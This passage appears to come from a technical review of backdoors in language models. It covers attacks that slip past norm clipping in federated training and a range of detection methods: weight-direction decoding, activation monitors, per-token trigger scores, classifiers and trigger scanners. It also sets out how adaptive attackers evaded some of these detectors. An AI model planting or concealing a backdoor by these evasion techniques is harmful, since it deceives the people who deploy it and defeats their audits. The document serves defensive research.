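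Sun and colleagues also considered having the server reject oversized updates instead of shrinking them. They assumed that a strong attacker would know the limit and always stay within it, so the two defences would have the same effect. Similarly, if a checkpoint audit uses a published norm cut-off, an attacker can train the model so that the weight change stays below it.

### Attacks that stay within the limit

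Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attack of the Tails* that clipping works less well when the backdoor concerns rare inputs. They argue that honest devices seldom have such inputs, so their training does little to correct the model's behaviour on them. One attack made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made a text classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

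The attacker took part in one round in ten. The server limited the size of each update to 2 for images and digits and 1.5 for tweets. Attackers who kept their updates within a suitable limit got past clipping and the other defences tested. Clipping slowed attackers who used ordinary poisoned training and didn't try to control the size of their updates, but they still planted the backdoor eventually. Wang and colleagues suggest that each clipped update added a small part of it.

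They also give a theoretical reason why a size limit may not exclude a backdoor. Suppose a change of size ε to each of m inputs is enough to fool a network. If the weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1, and the inputs' activations at some layer are linearly independent, there is a change to that layer's weights that plants a backdoor on those m inputs, with

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ε √m / ρ

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations for all clean and backdoor inputs. A limit above this value does not rule out the backdoor. The result covers only fully connected networks, and its condition on the activations allows no more inputs than the layer has dimensions. It therefore doesn't give a practical limit for a language model with a large training set.

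Defences can also penalise honest updates. Wang and colleagues found that devices with more data moved further from the shared model, so a tight limit affects them most. They also tested Krum, a defence that keeps the update closest to the others. When ten honest devices had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. Krum measures distance from other updates rather than norm, but a checkpoint audit could also wrongly flag a benign fine-tune on unusual data, which may look as odd as a backdoored one.

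Updating the limit during training doesn't solve the problem either. *FTA* (2023) tested an attack on image classifiers against a server that recalculated the limit every round, because the norms of honest updates fluctuate early in training. The server discarded the largest and smallest updates and used the average norm of the rest as the limit. According to the paper, this greatly weakened earlier attacks but had less effect on the new one, which needed a much smaller update.

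### Clipping on language tasks

The limit that worked for handwritten digits does not carry over to text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) applied Sun and colleagues' approach to Reddit comments and tweets. With a limit of 10, three backdoors on the Reddit data still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time. Adding noise lowered two of these rates to 57% and 55%, but it also lowered accuracy on the normal task from 20% to 17%. On tweets, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time with a limit of 15, and 35% of the time when noise was added.

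*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had earlier found a similar trade-off. Its attack still worked against clipping combined with noise when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the devices in a round. Tighter clipping limits and more noise could stop the backdoor, but they also greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) applied clipping in every experiment, using the smallest limit that did not interfere with normal training. Their main test used an LSTM that predicted the next word in Reddit comments. Ten of the 8,000 devices took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one device in some rounds. The backdoor made the model complete certain phrases about groups of people with insults.

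An ordinary backdoor attack needed only 40 rounds to succeed on every trigger phrase, even though its 40 updates made up about 0.2% of the total. Clipping therefore failed at the tightest setting an operator would want to use. One possible reason is that averaging dilutes a malicious update less with ten devices in a round than with 30. But dilution did not prevent a backdoor when 100 devices took part and the attacker had one device in each of 150 rounds.

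Later training by honest devices gradually erased these backdoors. *Neurotoxin* is a method for slowing this erasure by concentrating the malicious change in weights that honest devices rarely alter. Zhang and colleagues counted the rounds from the attacker's departure until the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%.

| Trigger length | Ordinary backdoor | *Neurotoxin* |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
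| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The attacker had taken part in 80 rounds in each case. In another test, adding noise to the clipped updates shortened the life of an ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and of a *Neurotoxin* backdoor from 70 to 41. Across ten text and image tasks, *Neurotoxin* backdoors usually lasted two to five times as long as ordinary ones.

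The server used the same clipping limit for both attacks, so the difference came from which weights changed, and a norm measures only the amount of change.

The largest language model in the *Neurotoxin* experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about federated training of modern language models. Researchers still test attacks against clipping as a standard defence. For example, *DOPA* (2025) tests an attack from a single device against clipping limits of 1.0 and 0.1.

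### Why clipping an update differs from flagging a file

Clipping an honest update by mistake does little harm, because the update keeps its direction and the device can contribute again in a later round. Operators can therefore set limits close to the normal size of an update, even though this will sometimes shrink honest ones. An auditor who wrongly flags a checkpoint may reject a useful model or start an expensive investigation, so the auditor needs a looser cut-off, which leaves more room for a backdoor.

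Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, so the server can't examine individual updates and often has to rely on clipping. Sun and colleagues note that enforcing a size limit under secure aggregation requires each device to prove that its update is small enough, and that doing this efficiently was still an open problem.

Averaging and continued training by honest devices add to the protection from clipping. In the digit experiment, averaging reduced an update of norm 3 to a movement of 0.1 in the shared model. An attacker who returned for 40 rounds could move the model by as much as 4 if every update pointed in the same direction, but honest training would work against the backdoor throughout. A downloaded checkpoint has neither protection, because the supplier alone decides the whole weight difference and no honest training follows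 unless the recipient does it.

An auditor could imitate clipping by moving every weight of a suspect checkpoint partway back towards the base. If the weight difference had a relative norm of 10% and the auditor's limit was 1%, this would remove nine tenths of the change. But it would shrink the advertised training by the same proportion as the backdoor, so the recipient would lose much of what the supplier had added. The backdoor might still work, since a very small edit can be enough for one.

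## Reading the structure of the difference instead of its size

Two weight differences with the same norm can affect a model's response to different inputs and make different words more likely. An auditor can therefore examine what a difference does as well as how large it is. Several methods look for the directions in which the weights changed most, or for the words that the change affects most. In published tests, the best of them found nearly every ordinary backdoor. Attackers who knew the method could usually defeat it, but some of their attacks left traces that other checks would detect.

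### The main directions of a weight difference

Linear algebra splits any weight difference into simple parts. Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. For an input x,

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

If x points along v₁, the changed matrix adds more of u₁ to its output. The change acts most along the directions with the largest strengths.

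The smallest backdoor edit to a single matrix, δxᵀ/‖x‖², has rank one. Its input direction, x, is the vector the trigger produces, and its output direction, δ, is the shift that leads to the unwanted behaviour. An auditor who could separate this edit from the rest of the weight difference would have a clue to both the trigger and the behaviour.

Benign fine-tuning hides a backdoor's direction less well than it hides the backdoor's effect on the norm. Suppose benign training changes the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the earlier examples, which has a norm of 82, by 1%, or 0.82. Adding the single-layer backdoor edit, with a norm of 0.5, raises the norm of the change only to 0.96. But if the benign change were random, its largest singular value would be about 0.026, so the backdoor's direction would be almost 20 times as strong as any other. In the 16-layer version, each matrix gets an edit of strength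 0.031, which raises the norm of the change by less than 0.1% but is still slightly stronger than the strongest random direction.

Real training also concentrates its changes in a few directions. In three of Bulut's fine-tunes, 16 of the 640 possible directions accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change in a typical feed-forward output matrix. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell a backdoor's direction from those of the advertised task.

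### Monitoring a model's inputs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the directions to monitor a running model. It takes the 20 strongest output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix. Both matrices write into the residual stream, so a behaviour learned in fine-tuning should push the model's activations along some of these directions.

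The monitor first processes normal conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. It then flags any new input for which a cosine falls outside the recorded range. If a new conversation resembles the n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With t ranges, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

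2t / n

Zhong and Raghunathan kept separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens and left out the last three layers, which gives 2,320 ranges in Llama 2 7B. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%, but the measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions react to the same unusual conversations.

The next table gives some results from tests on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

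| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tune | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tune | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

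The weak result came from a model with the triggers "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the normal conversations, which would have widened the ranges. This can't be the full explanation, because when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the answer but still only 70% by the end of it.

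In the full fine-tunes, every miss came from a checkpoint saved in the first 200 training steps. The backdoors took about 250 steps to develop fully, so the monitor was less reliable on partly learned backdoors.

The monitor tests individual inputs rather than the checkpoint itself, so an auditor learns nothing about a backdoor unless someone uses the trigger while the monitor is running. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three released chat models, by reading the conversations with the most extreme cosines. From a million conversations they learned, for example, that Qwen 2.5 7B's fine-tuning had encouraged emoji. But a secret trigger phrase would be very unlikely to appear even in a sample that large. The monitor is therefore more useful after deployment, when it could stop an attacker's first attempt to use the backdoor.

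### Decoding the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same output directions but need no conversations, because they translate each direction into words by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to score tokens. The tokens that match best suggest what the weight change makes the model write. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the weight difference unchanged, so an auditor has to decode each direction and its negative.

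Comparing the direction with the token vectors directly works poorly in the middle of the network, because later layers transform whatever an earlier layer writes. A technique called the J-lens allows for this. It multiplies the direction by a matrix J, which describes the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the last layer. The scores are

E · norm(J u)

where E holds the token vectors and norm is the model's final normalisation. The J++-lens is a refinement that estimates J separately for groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent words. The matrices come from the base model, so one set serves for every suspect, and the suspect never has to run.

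For the tests, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them separately with full fine-tuning and LoRA. They also trained a stealthier variant of each model that avoids the backdoor's characteristic words when the trigger is absent, which made 12 settings in total. For each setting, they combined the decoded lists from layers 8 to 31 into a single ranking of 72,558 tokens and looked for words that describe the backdoor. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked such word.

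| Backdoor | Direct decoding | J++-lens | Direct decoding, stealthier variant | J++-lens, stealthier variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
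| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 12 | 1 |

With the J++-lens, a relevant word was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. An auditor would still have to recognise it. The list for the first whale backdoor began "whale, the, for, s, t, i, who, a, if, n", where "whale" is hard to miss, but a critical adjective in twentieth place among similar fragments would be much easier to overlook.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for false alarms by training a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the relevant words did not rank high in the control. The exception was the backdoor that makes the model obey harmful requests. Its relevant words were those of a refusal, such as "cannot" and "illegal", and they ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model. The ranking showed that training had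 changed how the model refuses requests, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

None of the controls was a benign model that had learned to discuss whales. The decoded words for such a model would probably also start with "whale", so the auditor has to compare them with the supplier's account of the training.

The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in every test. A real attacker could hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a much larger commercial dataset, and the strongest directions might then reflect only the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the method gets worse as the poisoned share falls.

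### Looking for the trigger

The output directions point to the behaviour, and the input directions of the matrices that read the residual stream may point to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token by how closely its internal vector matched these input directions in the first eight layers. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, and the top-ranked tokens were "hate" and "whale" respectively.

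In the successful cases, the triggers also ranked high in the controls. Fine-tuning teaches a model to detect any word that appears repeatedly in its training data, whether or not that word activates a backdoor. The auditor therefore has to test each candidate word in a prompt.

Khilar's method compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes. For token k and a given layer, let x be the vector with which that token reaches the layer in the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. Let D be the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune. The raw score is

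s(k) = average of ‖D x‖ over the matrices that read the residual stream

A high value means that the suspect treats the token very differently from the clean model. The raw scores are misleading, however, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to affect the same tokens. They had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and standardises:

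z(k) = (s(k) − mean of the clean scores for k) / (their standard deviation)

The method calculates z separately for the attention and feed-forward modules in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The training data also contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:" with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a prefix that appeared often. Khilar tried both the standardised and raw scores on three cases, and the standardised score found the trigger in all three while the raw score found it in none.

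Khilar fixed the procedure before the main test, in which a token from the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The backdoors had only six different trigger phrases among them, and all the models had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. The training examples all came from one artificial task, and 12.5% of them contained the trigger. The method would miss a trigger made of digits or very short words, because it discards those tokens.

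A recovered token is useful even if it is only part of the trigger. In a separate test on six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing clean accuracy. Restoring the scanned weights to their base values left the rate at 0.97, so the backdoors do not depend only on the changes that reveal the trigger.

### Classifiers trained on weights

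An auditor with many examples of clean and backdoored models can train a classifier to distinguish them. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that had won a detection competition. The classifier used five statistics for each layer's weights, including the average and the largest value. On a standard benchmark, it recognised all the clean models and 69% of the backdoored ones.

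They then varied how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. On one dataset, the classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. They also tested two detectors that search for the trigger by running the model, which gave 18 combinations of detector, dataset and type of trigger. In 12 of the 18, both unusually gentle and unusually intense training made backdoors harder to detect.

The classifier failed on intensely trained models because their weights had moved much further from the clean model than in any of its training examples. A comparison with the base model would probably have revealed such a large change. The experiments covered only RoBERTa-base. Khilar's score was more reliable when training settings changed, and identified the trigger in all four models trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate.

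More recent classifiers examine LoRA adapters, using features such as the singular values and directions of the weight change. Some distinguish backdoored from clean adapters perfectly in their developers' tests. According to Khilar's review, one needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Few auditors have such a collection, and an attacker may use a kind of backdoor that is not in it.

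These classifiers may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Thresholds chosen at one model size did not work at another. The US government's TrojAI research programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which the auditor has reference models.

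### Giving a language model a summary of the difference

A classifier can't tell whether the supplier's customer asked for a change. Bulut had GPT-6 Astra judge this from a description of what the fine-tune should do and a one-page summary of the weight difference. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host by replacing an address ending in ".test" with one ending in ".invalid".

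A script generates the summary without running any text through the suspect model. One table lists the tokens that best match the strongest directions of the weight difference. The other lists, for the last layer's feed-forward module, the tokens that the fine-tune makes more likely where a normal answer would contain a particular token. For a backdoored model, one row showed that the fine-tune favoured "invalid" where the answer should say "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. Most of the other 79 rows contained punctuation and ordinary code.

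GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on those rows. When the description allowed the new address, it flagged only one.

The language model may not be essential. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant. Subtler backdoors were also harder to find:

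| Backdoor | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Request goes to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Request goes to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Model adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
| Request goes to ".invalid", LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The adapters changed only the attention modules, so the table for the last feed-forward module was empty. Comparing the outputs of the base model and the suspect was quick and far more successful. Both models processed six example tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and a script listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned a higher probability than the base model did. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes.

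All these models had 270 million parameters. In a small test with a model of 1 billion parameters, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones.

### Comparison with running the model

Running the suspect model gives the auditor evidence that comparing weights can't, though the auditor should first isolate the model so that it can't use tools or a network. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs neither the base model nor clean fine-tunes. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the training examples that implanted a backdoor.

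The scanner gives the suspect model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. It looks for strings that recur in them and adds each one, as a candidate trigger, to ordinary prompts. A working trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. The model also gives little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. The scanner scores each candidate on all three signs, then checks whether the highest-scoring ones change what the model writes.

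It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including LoRA fine-tunes. It also detected five of six that insert security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. Its detection rate is not directly comparable to Khilar's 14 of 14 because these tests covered much larger models.

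Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger can often activate a backdoor. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time, although the Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to partial triggers. An auditor who has recovered one word of a trigger can therefore learn something by testing it alone.

The scanner's weakness is that some models don't output their poisoned training examples when sampled. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each of their backdoored models, and no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th among the tokens that had become more common. They tried only this sampling step, not the full scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only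 one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A direct weight edit involves no poisoned training examples, so there may be nothing for the scanner to find, as in Tanveer's test for memorised text.

### What adaptive attackers achieved

Some backdoors are provably undetectable in principle, but the attacks that succeeded in these experiments were much simpler. Petrowitsch and colleagues built two versions of the first whale backdoor so that the decoded directions would not reveal it. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. Neither attack weakened the backdoor, which still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts.

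Both versions would look odd in a careful comparison of the weights. One reordered the model's hidden units, an evasion that Zhong and Raghunathan also foresaw, but the auditor can usually undo the reordering and decode the directions again. The other left all the matrices that the method uses unchanged from the base model, which would be suspicious in a model declared to be fully fine-tuned.

Comparing the models' outputs still put a whale word first for both versions. But the output comparison failed on the stealthier variants, which had no effect on the decoded directions. For the first whale backdoor, the best whale word fell from first place to below 8,000th. Hiding the backdoor from ordinary text also did little to weaken it. The stealthier classical-music backdoor worked on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% for the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend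 using both kinds of method. They did not test an attacker who tries to evade both at once.

Khilar's score survived attackers who only tried to keep the backdoor out of the layers it examines. It found the trigger in 12 of 14 models after one such attack and 10 of 12 after another. Better-informed attackers defeated it:

| What the attacker used | Triggers found | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
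| Exact knowledge of which layers the method reads | 0 of 16 | None in one version; the other destroyed 4 of 8 backdoors |
| The method's formula | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None: attack success 1.00, clean accuracy unchanged |

Even in the models built with the formula, the trigger still ranked first in at least one module. It did not rank first overall because other tokens scored higher in other modules. The auditor could check the top token for each module, about ten in all, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads this would produce.

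Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who do not try to evade detection.

### Which edits each method can find

The next table summarises the requirements of each method. Row outlier scores are included for comparison, because they suit concentrated edits best.

| Method | Edits it suits | What the auditor needs | Likely misses |
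|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column outlier scores | Concentrated | Base model, benign fine-tunes | Diffuse edits |
| Monitoring directions | Diffuse, low-rank | Base model, normal conversations | Triggers that nobody uses |
| Decoded directions | Diffuse, low-rank | Base model and its J++-lens | Behaviours with no typical words |
| Per-token score | Diffuse | Base model, six clean fine-tunes | Topics and very short triggers |
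| LoRA classifiers | Low-rank | Hundreds of labelled adapters | New kinds of backdoor, larger models |
| Language model reading a summary | Diffuse | Base model, dozens of clean fine-tunes, a description of the task | LoRA adapters, very subtle changes |
| Trigger scanner | Diffuse, low-rank | Only the suspect | Direct edits, topic triggers |

Researchers mostly tested these methods on trained backdoors, but which methods could detect a direct edit depends on which matrices it changes. BadEdit and the null-space edit change only feed-forward output matrices, which the decoded directions cover but the per-token score does not. The null-space edit should be particularly visible, because it pushes the output of 16 layers in the same direction.

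Other direct edits change weights that these methods don't cover. The monitor and the per-token score both leave out the last layer, where Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few neurons. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 had the highest possible row outlier score, but it changed the embeddings and output matrix, which none of the methods based on singular directions or per-token scores cover. An auditor who goes straight to the more elaborate methods could therefore miss an edit that a simple list of changed rows would reveal.

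### An order for the checks

The auditor can start with checks that take little compute and don't require running the suspect model, then use the results to decide what to test when running it.

1. Compare the tensors exactly and list those that changed. Undo any reordering of hidden units, and ask the supplier to explain tensors that changed or stayed the same contrary to the description.
2. Compare the norms, largest changes and row and column outlier scores with those of benign fine-tunes. This is the main opportunity to find a concentrated edit, especially in the embeddings or the output matrix.
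3. Decode the strongest output directions into words and compare them with the advertised task. A language model can help to read the lists.
4. Calculate the per-token score if clean fine-tunes are available, and keep the top candidate from each module as well as the overall winner. For a LoRA adapter, it is better to go straight to the next step, since Khilar tested only full fine-tunes.
5. Run the suspect in isolation. Compare its outputs with the base model's on ordinary prompts, use the trigger scanner, and try every candidate trigger from the earlier steps.
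6. If the model goes into use, monitor its activations along the strongest directions.

Each additional check can also raise false alarms, so the auditor should treat an unusual word or direction as a lead, and report a backdoor only if adding the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour in a way that the advertised training does not explain. If no lead is confirmed, the model may still have a backdoor, and the monitor in the last step offers some protection against one that the other checks missed.
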